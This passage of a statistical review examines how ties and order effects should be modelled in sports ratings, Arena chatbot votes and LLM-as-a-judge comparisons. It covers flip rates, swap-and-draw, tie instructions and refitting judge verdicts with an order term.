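| κ-Elo, ν = 0.7 | 0.97 |
| κ-Elo, ν = 1 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary Elo ratings, predictions with ν = 1 | 0.98 |

With ν = 0.7 and scores rounded to two decimal places, κ-Elo beat the hybrid in five seasons, lost in two and tied in three. Its largest advantage was 0.03, in both 2014–15 and 2018–19.

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both methods predict with ν = 1 and differ only in how they rate the teams. Their scores are almost identical, so fitting the draw rate improved the predicted probability of a draw but had little effect on the ratings. This may be partly because each team plays every other team once at home and once away. In a balanced tournament like this, half-wins and Davidson's model rank teams in the same order.

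Szczecinski and Djebbi nevertheless recommend ν = 1 over 0.7. They find it counterintuitive for a model to give a slightly stronger home team a higher probability of losing than of drawing, and only ν ≥ 1 rules this out. The records don't support this restriction. If equal teams draw a quarter of their matches, each wins 37.5%, so a defeat is more likely than a draw. The restriction would suit AI judges even less, since some of them almost never declare a tie.

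The football study gave every home team the same advantage and did not test whether this order effect is constant. The advantage is equivalent to b = 0.69, which doubles the odds of a win over a loss, and is much larger than White's advantage in chess.

A league season would allow a test of whether home advantage grows with team strength, because each pair of teams meets in both orders, like a pair of responses shown to a judge twice. With b = 0.69, pairs in which the home side won both matches should outnumber pairs in which the away side won both by four to one, whatever the gap in strength between the teams. The test would compare this ratio for pairs of strong teams and pairs of weak teams. But the two matches can be months apart, and injuries or transfers may change the teams in between. An AI judge can see the same two texts in both orders under identical conditions.

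### Chatbot votes: draws depend on the question

People's votes on chatbots are closer to preference labels than sports results are. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, users vote on two models' responses to their own prompts and can call a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* whether such a draw shows that the two models are equally strong.

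They used three sets of votes: 106,000 on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 on 17 models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

#### Ratings that ignore draws

Tang and colleagues first tested what happens when a rating system skips updates after draws. They went through the votes in order of time, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a draw if the two models' expected scores were within a set margin of each other. They chose this margin with draw updates switched on, which favoured the usual method. They still counted draws when measuring accuracy.

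They did this for four systems: Elo; an online version of Bradley-Terry; Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is; and TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random.

| Rating system | Change in accuracy, draws skipped | Change, random updates skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | +1.1% | −0.1% |
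| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

These are relative changes, averaged over the three sets of votes, and they are small in absolute terms. On the search votes, for example, skipping draws raised the accuracy of Bradley-Terry from 46.28% to 47.29%. Predictions of draws also improved at every margin that Tang and colleagues tried.

Tang and colleagues conclude that draws largely do not indicate that two models are equal. The experiment is also consistent with a narrower explanation, that counting a draw as half a win is a poor way to use it. Elo, for instance, treats a draw as if equal models drew half the time, so it pulls the two ratings together more strongly than these votes justify. TrueSkill, which has an explicit threshold for draws, gained least from ignoring them. Tang and colleagues suggest that Elo may also have gained so much because it has no measure of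 uncertainty, and the experiment can't separate this explanation from the one about how Elo treats draws.

In Davidson's model, counting draws as half-wins corresponds to fixing ν at 2. Skipping draws corresponds to the opposite extreme, in which every pair of models has its own ν and a pair's draws carry no information about the gap in strength between them. Tang and colleagues did not test the option in between, a single ν fitted for all pairs, as in κ-Elo.

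Statisticians have also proposed giving each pair of chatbots its own Rao-Kupper threshold, calculated from a few numbers per model. Without a restriction like this, 55 models would need 1,485 thresholds, each estimated from about 70 votes. Extra thresholds will improve the fit to past votes, but they also weaken the link between draws and how evenly matched two models are, for the same reason that a separate ν for each pair does.

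#### Easy and objective prompts

Tang and colleagues sampled 3,000 text votes and had GPT-4.1 rate each prompt from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were more common on prompts rated 0 for difficulty (risk ratio 1.37) and on those rated 0 for subjectivity (risk ratio 1.35). If 35% of votes are normally draws, a risk ratio of 1.37 corresponds to a rate of 48%. Most other ratings made no significant difference, although the most subjective prompts produced fewer draws.

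Tang and colleagues' explanation is that almost any model can answer a very easy question, and that two models are more likely to give the same answer when only one answer is correct. If so, a draw on an easy prompt may well mean that the two responses are equally good. A tie can therefore be good evidence for a reward model, which has to score these particular responses, even when it is poor evidence for a leaderboard, which ranks the models that wrote them.

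People may also care less about small differences between answers to a trivial question, so they call a draw more readily even when one answer is better. In Davidson's model, v is smaller on easy prompts under the first explanation, and ν is larger under the second. Either could produce the observed effect. If ν = 1, the tie rate rises by a factor of 1.37 when the gap between responses falls from 2.0 to 0. For two equally good responses, it rises by the same factor when ν goes from 1 to 1.7.

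The votes that do have a winner could show whether easy prompts shrink the gap between models or only make people readier to call a draw. If the gap shrinks, these votes on easy prompts should split almost evenly between stronger and weaker models. If people are only readier to call a draw, the stronger model should win as large a share of them as it does on harder prompts.

A draw can also mean that both responses were bad. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of Arena's vote data with 128,287 items, codes an ordinary tie as ½ but a "both bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. This may help measure how often a model satisfies its users, but it doesn't suit a Bradley-Terry fit, in which the two sides' scores must add up to one.

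#### Why closeness predicted so little

Tang and colleagues also sorted all 106,000 text votes by the difference between the two models' ratings. If draws indicate that two models are close in ability, draws should become rarer as this difference grows. The risk ratio for draws stayed near 1 except in the largest tenth of the differences, where it was between 0.89 and 0.96. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that draws have little to do with equal ability.

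The standard tie models predict something similar when the ratings are close. Suppose equally rated chatbots draw a third of the time and ratings count a draw as half a win. For chatbots 100 rating points apart, Davidson's model predicts 6% fewer draws than for equally rated ones, and the Rao-Kupper model predicts 9% fewer. At 200 points, the reductions are 21% and 29%. The top ten chatbots in an example that LMArena published from 2025 votes spanned only 63 points.

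Tang and colleagues grouped the differences by percentile, not by size. If the largest tenth of the differences were around 100 points, the result agrees with both statistical models. If they were well above 200, both models predict too steep a fall. A likely reason for a shallow curve is that responses from the same two chatbots vary widely from prompt to prompt, so the overall difference between the chatbots is only a small part of the difference a voter sees.

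### Who meets whom

None of these studies assigned the conditions at random, so they provide limited evidence about causes. Tournament organisers decide which chess players meet. Arena chooses the models, but users write the prompts, and people who ask easy questions may also be more willing to vote "draw". An experiment would have to give the same voters prompts of different difficulty.

The records usually don't contain the same contest in both orders. US Open chess players face each opponent only once in a tournament, so no pair plays again with the colours reversed. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that Arena's prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. Each model appears on both sides across many Arena votes, so analysts can detect an average preference for the left-hand side, but they can't tell whether a particular voter would have given a different verdict if the sides had been swapped.

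### How Arena ranks chatbots now

Arena's *FAQ* says the site ranks models with Bradley-Terry, partly because it is easy to extend with additional terms. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the release of the code behind all its leaderboards, lists two versions of the model, one plain and one with extra terms that adjust for the style of a response. Neither has a tie parameter, so a tie can enter the calculation only as a score between a win and a loss. Tang and colleagues describe Arena's online version as treating each draw as one win plus one loss.

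(The ties that appear in Arena's rankings are a separate matter. Arena reports a range of possible ranks for each model, based on how far the confidence intervals overlap, and this does not depend on whether users called a draw.)

Arena now corrects for order in some of its votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly sampled models, and in May it began counting the resulting votes in its leaderboards. These votes were biased towards the model on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to.

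Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model for its text, vision, search and document rankings. The first term models an order effect, as Davidson and Beaver's b does, but applies only to votes from these converted chats. Arena describes both biases as new, which suggests that the order effect depends on how a comparison comes about, even on the same website with the same kind of voter.

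Arena also handles ties differently in the new votes. It drops a vote from a converted chat if the user skips it, so every remaining vote has a winner. If ties elsewhere on the site still count as half-wins, the leaderboard now combines votes scored under two rules, which put the gaps between models on different scales. This could matter when one model has a larger share of the new votes than another.

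Since October 2025, Arena has also filtered out a small set of votes that would be useful for studying order effects and ties. These votes come from brief periods when Arena served the same model from two sources at once, so voters occasionally compared a model with itself. The two responses would usually differ, but neither side could be better on average, so these votes could serve much the same purpose as identical pairs in a taste test.

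## Experiments that swap, repeat and duplicate what an AI judge sees

Researchers can show an AI judge the same two responses as often as they like, in either order. This is rarely possible with records of chess games or chatbot votes. Each query starts afresh, so earlier showings don't affect later ones. Researchers have swapped the responses, repeated a query unchanged, shown two copies of one response, and varied the instructions about ties.

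### Swapping against repeating

Most studies of order effects swap the responses and count how often the verdict changes. This flip rate mixes the order effect with chance. Suppose a judge always names a winner, and picks response i with probability p₁ when i comes first and p₂ when it comes second. If chance acts independently on each query, the two orders give different winners with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Repeating the query without a swap gives different winners with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) in one order and 2p₂(1 − p₂) in the other. Subtracting the average of these two repeat rates from the swap rate leaves

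(p₁ − p₂)²

This is zero when order has no effect, so comparing swaps with repeats isolates the order effect, which neither rate does alone. For the judge with v = 1 and b = ln 4, the probabilities are 0.916 and 0.405. Its verdict changes on 57.9% of swaps but also on 31.8% of repeats, so chance alone would produce more than half of the flips. A judge that always picks the first slot changes its verdict on every swap and on no repeats.

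Huang and colleagues ran both tests on five judges, using 616 pairs of edited images. Each pair showed two attempts at the same edit, and the judge could pick either or call a tie. They minimized randomness in the judges' output by setting the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it. For Qwen3.5, swapping reversed 60.9% of decisions and repeating reversed 10.5%. Ignoring ties, the difference of about 0.50 is the average of (p₁ − p₂)², so moving an image to the other slot typically changed its probability of winning by about 0.7. A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, reversed 45.5% of 578 decisions after a swap and 1.2% of 590 after a repeat.

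The other judges were more consistent than Qwen3.5, which gave the same verdict in both orders on 35% of pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 90%, GPT-5.5 on 85%, Kimi K2.5 on 80%, and GPT-4o with a published scoring rubric called VIEScore on 69%. These figures also count a change to or from a tie as a flip.

An identical repeat may be too lenient a baseline, because swapping changes the prompt and any change, even one unrelated to position, might flip a close verdict. A separate test, in which the same judges rated single images, offers partial evidence. Huang and colleagues re-saved each image as a high-quality JPEG, which should make no difference. Qwen3.5's rating for editing quality moved by about 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 0.25 when they repeated the query. The harmless change therefore affected this judge slightly more than a repeat did, but the gap was much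 smaller than the sixfold difference between swaps and repeats.

Flip rates are harder to interpret when an experiment doesn't also repeat comparisons in the same order. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement at four places in the same answer and asked eight judges to compare the versions on questions such as which read more naturally. The steadiest judge changed its verdict on 24.4% of swaps, and the average across judges was 31.4%. These rates are high for a panel that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But when a judge may declare ties, independent verdicts can disagree on up to two-thirds of pairs, so the swaps alone can't rule out chance as the cause of the flips.

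### Easy and hard pairs

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, a test with 650 questions and six answers to each. Thirteen judges compared all 15 pairs of answers to every question in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table shows how often the two verdicts on a pair conflicted, including cases where only one verdict was a tie.

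| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged the answers to a sample of 50 questions. The two orders of each pair went to different students, so these figures also include disagreement between people. They show how hard the pairs were, but they don't measure an order effect in people.

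All thirteen judges were less consistent on the hard pairs. A constant order effect changes more verdicts when the quality gap is small, so the drop in consistency doesn't show that judges rely more on position when the choice is difficult.

In the advertising study, the average flip rate was 28.9% when Ai and colleagues labelled the advertisement as sponsored and 33.9% when they did not, with the comparisons otherwise the same. A smaller gap between responses may also explain the higher rate without the label, since a visible label may widen the gap by making the placement matter more.

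SAGE's creators offer a different explanation for inconsistency, which they call situational preference. They propose that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had the judge write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every pair. This reduced conflicting verdicts by 16.1%, leaving most of them unexplained. Situational preference also can't explain why swapping the answers in a pair changes the verdict, unless their order influences the criteria. Written criteria might help simply by making the judge more sensitive to quality.

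### Preference cycles

For each question, SAGE also finds the smallest number of the judge's 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking of the six answers, with ties allowed. GPT-5 Chat averaged 2.2 changes on easy questions and 6.7 on hard ones.

These scores mostly count pairs on which a judge's two verdicts conflict, so they provide little information about cycles. When the two verdicts on a pair conflict, at least one has to change to fit any ranking. GPT-5 Chat gave conflicting verdicts on an average of 6.54 of the 15 pairs per hard question (43.6%), which leaves 0.16 of its score of 6.70 for everything else. Across the thirteen judges, this remainder ranges from 0.16 to 0.86 verdicts per hard question, and pairs with conflicting verdicts account for at least 89% of every judge's score.

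The remainder understates the number of cycles because the calculation can settle an inconsistent pair in whichever direction fits the ranking, so a cycle that runs through that pair may disappear. But cycles among consistent verdicts appear to be a small problem compared with inconsistency between the two orders.

The ranking score also predicts a judge's errors no better than the flip rate does. In the SAGE study, the rank correlation with error rate across the thirteen judges was 0.80 for the flip rate and 0.79 for the ranking score on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better and the other is often superficially attractive. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.88. An evaluator who already has verdicts in both orders therefore gains little from also searching for cycles.

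### Two copies of the same response

*The Format is the Filter* gave three judges 4,000 comparisons each between a response and an exact copy of it. The judges also compared 500 pairs of different responses in both orders. Averaging the two verdicts on each pair, on the five-grade scale from "A much better" to "B much better", gives the preference for the first slot.

| Judge | Ties on identical pairs | Preference for the first slot on different pairs |
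|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | −0.33 grades |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.8% | −0.33 grades |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 42.3% | +0.89 grades |

Two of these judges declare ties far more often than the people who tasted identical chips and juices. Nemotron's average verdict on identical pairs was 0.92 grades in favour of the first copy. An average this high means that at least 86% of the verdicts that weren't ties favoured that copy. The 0.92 is very close to the 0.89 from non-identical pairs, so identical pairs measured this judge's order effect well.

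Judging only by their ties on identical pairs, Qwen and DeepSeek would seem to have almost no order effect, yet both leaned towards the second slot by about a third of a grade when the responses differed (95% interval −0.42 to −0.24 for each). A lean of this size can have large consequences. In a tournament that always showed the earlier-listed response first, DeepSeek rated the last of four responses highest on 44.6% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected without an order effect.

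Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found a similar contrast in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, tests whether judges favour answers that display citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash showed order effects when only one answer displayed citations. When given two identical plain answers, both judges returned a tie in every comparison (1,200 for Claude and 400 for DeepSeek). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order effect appears only when one of the answers displays citations.

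There are at least two other explanations. A language model can recognise that two texts match and call a tie without weighing their quality, so identical pairs never go through the comparison that produces the order effect. Or the order effect may be constant but smaller than the difference the judge requires before it names a winner. In the Rao-Kupper model with very little noise, a judge with b = 0.5 and α = 1 always ties on identical responses. If the responses differ in quality by v = 0.8, the judge picks the better one when it comes first (0.8 + 0.5 is above 1) and calls a tie when it comes second (0.8 − 0.5 is below 1).

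Pairs whose winner changes when the order is swapped provide a test of the threshold explanation. For i to win when it comes first, v + b must exceed α. For j to win when it comes first, −v + b must exceed α. Adding the two conditions shows that b must exceed α. But v is zero for identical pairs, so the judge would then pick the first item instead of declaring a tie. If a judge hardly varies between repeats and always ties on identical pairs, but its winner changes with the order on other pairs, a constant order effect below the threshold can't explain its choices.

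*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 50 pairs of identical responses. The shares of verdicts favoring the first and second copies differed by at most four percentage points. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible, but the same judges still changed their verdicts when the order of responses was swapped. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o declared ties on about 4% of pairs in a single order, and swap-and-draw raised its tie rate to 21%. If it declared about as many ties in the other order, it must have picked different winners for around one pair in seven. Some of these conflicts may be due to chance, but 50 duplicate pairs are weak evidence that order has no effect.

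A better counterpart to the taste tester's identical pair is probably two different responses from the same model to the same prompt. If the experimenter assigns the responses to slots at random, neither slot holds the better one on average, and the judge can't call a tie simply because the texts match. SAGE's hard pairs already have this form. The share of first-slot verdicts on such pairs would measure the order effect under the judge's normal conditions.

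### Instructions about ties

TraceJudgeBench also shows how much the tie rate depends on the prompt. In one set of pairs, both answers had the same content, but only one displayed citations. With a plain instruction to choose the better answer, GPT-5.5 picked the cited one 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. A strict instruction turned all of these verdicts into ties, which is the right result.

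Zhao and colleagues then tested how the stricter instructions affected the AI judges' ability to detect real differences in quality. They built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the cited answer left out or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two people judged the pairs independently, and both preferred the complete, plain answer in 91 cases. The table shows how often the AI judges picked that answer under increasingly strict instructions. Almost all their other verdicts were ties.

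| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Judge correctness first, then completeness of support | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct and the same | 2% | 11% | 15% |

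The last row mainly shows that the judges followed the instruction to disregard differences in reasoning. The third and fourth rows are more worrying because their prompts resemble ones that evaluators use. The fourth prompt includes an instruction to use completeness as a tiebreaker, yet Claude called a tie in more than a quarter of comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three meanings of a tie. A tie is correct when both answers have the same content, can reasonably express uncertainty when people also see little difference, and hides a real difference when people clearly prefer one answer. To study the second case, they built another 100 pairs in which the plain answer was only slightly more specific. People called ties on 96% of these pairs, and the three judges called ties in 93–99.5% of comparisons under the third and fourth instructions.

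A tie rate alone can't show which meaning applies. Under the fourth instruction, Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs with a missing step, and people had called ties on only 5 of those 42. DeepSeek called a tie on 33 of the 100, and people had called ties on 5 of those 33.

Many of these ties depended on order. Claude called ties in 28.5% of comparisons but had at least one tie on 42% of pairs, so 27 pairs were ties in only one order and 15 were ties in both. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 24 and 9. Swap-and-draw would record all 42 of Claude's pairs as ties, although on most of them Claude picked the better answer in one order and called a tie in the other.

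The strictest instructions may not have been necessary. On the pairs with only a slight difference, GPT-5.5 picked the less specific cited answer 50.5% of the time under the plain instruction. The mildest warning reduced this to zero, as it did for Claude and DeepSeek. On the pairs with a missing step, the same warning worsened results by at most three percentage points.

Small changes in wording can greatly change a judge's labels. Zhao and colleagues tried other versions of the instructions with Claude on 50 pairs of answers about financial reports. With a paraphrase of the fourth instruction, Claude chose the more complete answer 91% of the time and declared no ties. A version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced only ties. As with the extra "no preference" options in taste tests, the wording of the question can change the tie parameter even when the judge's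 ability to see a difference stays the same. Labels collected with different tie instructions should not share one ν or α unless a check shows that the values agree.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a method with two queries. In the first, the model removed citations and source labels and listed each answer's claims, reasoning and missing support. In the second, it compared these lists. With this method, five judges picked the better answer on 96.5–100% of the pairs with a missing step. The method cost more than five times as much as an ordinary query, and much of the judging may have happened in the first query, which recorded what was missing. But the result shows that the models could detect differences in pairs they had called ties under the stricter instructions.

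### Does swap-and-draw improve accuracy?

Soumik tested swap-and-draw on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar. The table compares how well swap-and-draw and a single query agree with the correct label or the human verdict.

| Judge | MT-Bench, single query | MT-Bench, swap-and-draw | LLMBar, single query | LLMBar, swap-and-draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
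| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |

On MT-Bench, only the improvement of 4.7 points for Gemini Flash was statistically significant, and it did not survive a correction for the number of comparisons. On LLMBar, the losses for GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama did survive one. (Soumik's text puts the losses at 3 to 13 points, but the results table shows 1.5 to 11.1.)

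The opposite results follow largely from how Soumik scored ties. Every LLMBar pair has a better response, so a tie counts as wrong. If a judge names different winners in the two orders, one of its verdicts is right. A single query in random order therefore scores half a point on average, while swap-and-draw records a tie and scores nothing. Swap-and-draw loses half a percentage point for every 1% of pairs with different winners, however good the judge is. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points would be expected if it named different winners on about 22% of pairs. If a tie earned half a point, the average loss would be zero. The LLMBar result is therefore evidence that declaring ties lowers the score under this scoring rule, not that swapping makes a judge worse at recognising quality.

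On MT-Bench, people called ties on 24% of the pairs. If the judge picks different winners in the two orders on one of these pairs, swap-and-draw turns a certain error into a correct answer. If people chose a winner, the rule loses half a correct answer per pair on average, so it breaks even when people called ties on a third of the pairs where the judge was inconsistent. For Gemini Flash, 31 pairs became correct and 12 became wrong, so its inconsistent verdicts seem to have fallen disproportionately on pairs that people also found close. Inconsistency is some evidence that a pair is close, though much less clearly for the other judges.

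A judge can declare the right number of ties but on the wrong pairs. With a single query, Claude declared 98 ties on MT-Bench and people declared 97, but Claude had the lowest agreement of the five judges, at 58.0%. An analyst who adjusted ν to match the human tie rate would not have detected this problem. When Soumik asked Claude to reason step by step, it declared only 14 ties and its agreement rose to 65.2%.

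Huang and colleagues scored the rule differently. They measured how often it named a winner, and how often that winner matched the human preference.

| Judge | Winner named, single order | Correct when named | Winner named, both orders agree | Correct when named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
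| GPT-4o with VIEScore | 94.3% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.1% | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

Four judges were more accurate on the pairs where both orders gave the same verdict. The rule only removed pairs on which the judge was unreliable, without improving any individual verdict. Consistent verdicts can also be inaccurate. Qwen3.5's matched the human preference on just over a third of pairs, so the preference that remained after the swap tended to be the opposite of the human one.

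Huang and colleagues also tried a more lenient rule, which accepts a winner if the judge names it in one order and calls a tie in the other. For GPT-5.5, this raised the share of pairs with a winner from 80.8% to 87.0%, while accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 88.4%. A win in one order and a tie in the other therefore seems useful as evidence for the winner. Swap-and-average keeps some of this evidence by scoring the winner 0.75, whereas swap-and-draw treats the pair as a tie.

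### Is the order effect constant?

The order effect differs between judges. On the same 500 pairs, *The Format is the Filter* found a preference for the second slot in Qwen and DeepSeek and a much stronger preference for the first slot in Nemotron. Pooling their verdicts with one shared b would make the corrections wrong for all three judges and reverse their direction for some.

It is harder to tell whether b varies between pairs for the same judge. Flip rates do vary by task. On SAGE's hard pairs, GPT-5 Chat gave conflicting verdicts on 28.7% of mathematics pairs and 57.1% of pairs that tested precise instruction following. Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse pattern, with 65.3% on mathematics and 49.6% on instruction following, so the variation can't be explained only by some tasks being harder for every judge.

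But these differences don't require a different b for each task. A judge that is weak at mathematics may score a correct and an incorrect solution almost equally, so even a modest order effect will often decide the verdict. A stronger judge may score them far apart, or call a tie in both orders when both solutions are correct. Either would reduce its flip rate without any change in b.

Nemotron's preference for the first slot was almost the same on identical and different responses, which is some evidence that its order effect is stable. The results for the other judges are ambiguous because a tie threshold could hide a constant order effect on identical pairs, as could a judge recognizing that the responses are duplicates.

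A more direct test would calculate, separately for each task, the ratio of pairs where the judge picks the first slot both times to pairs where it picks the second slot both times. If the verdicts are independent, this ratio doesn't depend on the quality gaps. A flip rate adds the two counts, so it doesn't show their ratio. For example, a judge that picks the first slot twice on 20% of pairs and the second slot twice on 5% has the same 25% flip rate as a judge with 12.5% of each, but only the first judge favors one slot overall.

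## Refitting AI judge data with an order term

Flip rates measure how often a judge's verdict depends on order, but not what the judge would prefer without the order effect. To estimate that preference, an analyst has to fit a model with an order term to the verdicts. Liu and colleagues did this on a large scale, as did *DIAL*, and both compared the fitted scores with human votes.

### Separating sensitivity from position

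When several judges compare the same systems, some respond more strongly than others to a difference in quality. OSCAR, the model that Liu and colleagues propose, therefore gives every system a score s, shared by all judges, and every judge k a sensitivity γ_k. The log-odds that judge k picks the response in the first slot are

γ_k(s_first − s_second) + b_k + c_k L + f_k F

The first term is the quality gap according to judge k, and b_k is the judge's order effect. L is the log ratio of the two responses' lengths, measured in standard deviations. F is 1 if only the first response comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise.

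Suppose one response comes from a system whose score is 0.8 higher, and the judge's sensitivity is 1.5, so the perceived gap is 1.2. The order effect adds 0.5 to this response's log-odds if it comes first and subtracts 0.5 if it comes second. The response also gains 0.3 for being longer and 0.2 for coming from the judge's model family. Its log-odds are therefore 2.2 in the first slot and 1.2 in the second, or probabilities of 0.90 and 0.77. Averaging the two log-odds gives 1.7, which removes the order effect but still includes the 0.5 from length and family.

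OSCAR scores a tie as half a win for each side. Liu and colleagues fitted it to 65,208 verdicts that another team had released.

| Dataset | Judges | Systems compared | Prompts | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 18 | 45 | 990 | 35,839 |
| UltraFeedback | 20 | 17 | 9,010 | 9,726 |
| MT-Bench | 20 | 6 | 80 | 9,706 |
| Chatbot Arena | 10 | 20 | 8,691 | 9,937 |

The team that released the data had already published sensitivities for eight of the In-House judges, using a model without an order term. Judges that divided their verdicts more unevenly between the two slots had lower published sensitivities (rank correlation −0.98). The judges with low sensitivities may be poor at recognising quality, or they may only appear so because the model lacks an order term.

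### Judges that look insensitive

An order effect makes a judge's sensitivity appear smaller by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the judge's preference for the first slot when the responses are equally good. Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on the In-House data. They estimated the order effects and the systems' scores from 594 questions. On 198 other questions, they kept the scores fixed and estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, with and without its order effect.

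| Judge | D | Sensitivity without order term | Sensitivity with order term | Ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| deepseek-chat | −0.06 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.71 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Sensitivity rose for 14 of the 15 judges for which both estimates were above zero. On a log scale, the correlation between the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99.

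Part of this agreement follows from the method, because both estimates use the same verdicts and scores, and the second takes the order effect as given. If the gaps are small and the orders balanced, the ratio must algebraically be close to 1 − D², whatever the judge's verdicts are. The test therefore shows that the approximation works for gaps of realistic size, but it is much weaker evidence that the higher sensitivities are correct.

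The order term also didn't improve the sensitivity estimate for every biased judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of the In-House verdicts on pairs shown in both orders. Its estimated sensitivity was 0.10 without the order term and zero with it. Mixtral-8x7B's estimate also fell to zero. When a judge nearly always picks the same position, its verdicts contain too little information to show whether it can recognise quality.

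Some developers drop the judges with the lowest sensitivity. Adding an order term changed which judges were in the bottom three on three of the four datasets, and on MT-Bench only one of the original three remained. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral moved from 19th to 15th of 20 judges, and its sensitivity, scaled so that the two fits can be compared, rose from 0.014 to 0.604. The higher figure must be imprecise, because the average judge contributed fewer than 500 verdicts to this dataset, but the lower figure didn't justify dropping Mixtral either.

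Liu and colleagues also tested swap-and-average directly, using the In-House verdicts on pairs that a judge had seen in both orders. For the median judge, sensitivity was 0.93 times the estimate from the model with an order term, so swap-and-average loses little sensitivity with a typical judge from this group. It loses much more with the most biased judges, Llama 4 Scout (0.54 times) and gemma (0.71 times).

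### Predicting new verdicts and human votes

Log loss measures how well each model predicts verdicts on prompts it was not fitted to. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted one half would score 0.693.

| Dataset | Sensitivity only | Sensitivity and order | Order, length and family, equal sensitivity | The same with Davidson ties | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.487 | 0.481 |
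| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.450 | 0.442 | 0.436 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 0.537 | 0.531 | 0.522 |

The order term reduced log loss by 14% to 23%, far more than the length or family term did alone. Once the order term was in the model, adding the other two produced a statistically clear improvement only on Chatbot Arena.

These large reductions show that order strongly affects the verdicts, but they don't show that the systems' scores became more accurate. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 80% of the time, an order term cuts the log loss on such pairs from 0.693 to 0.500 by modeling the judge's preference for the first slot, without improving the estimate of either response's quality.

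Human votes are a better test of the scores. Liu and colleagues used 1,689 votes on the same MT-Bench responses. Without an order term, the AI verdicts ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding the term put GPT-4 first and all six systems in the same order as the human ranking. The scores also predicted individual human votes slightly better, with log loss falling from 0.569 to 0.560 (95% interval for the reduction 0.002 to 0.014). Adding length and family terms gave no further improvement.

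Refitting changed the leader, but this is a modest result because only the top two of the six systems swapped places. Liu and colleagues also prove that a small order effect hardly changes the scores if each judge sees each comparison equally often in both orders. The swap therefore suggests that the orders were unbalanced, that the two systems had close scores, or both.

### How much a tie term adds

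The models in the third and fourth columns of results in the table differ only in how they treat ties. Both give all judges the same sensitivity, but the one in the fourth column uses Davidson's model with a separate tie parameter for each judge. The tie term reduced log loss by less than 0.1% on the In-House data and by 0.9% to 1.8% on the other three datasets. The order term reduced it by at least ten times as much on every dataset.

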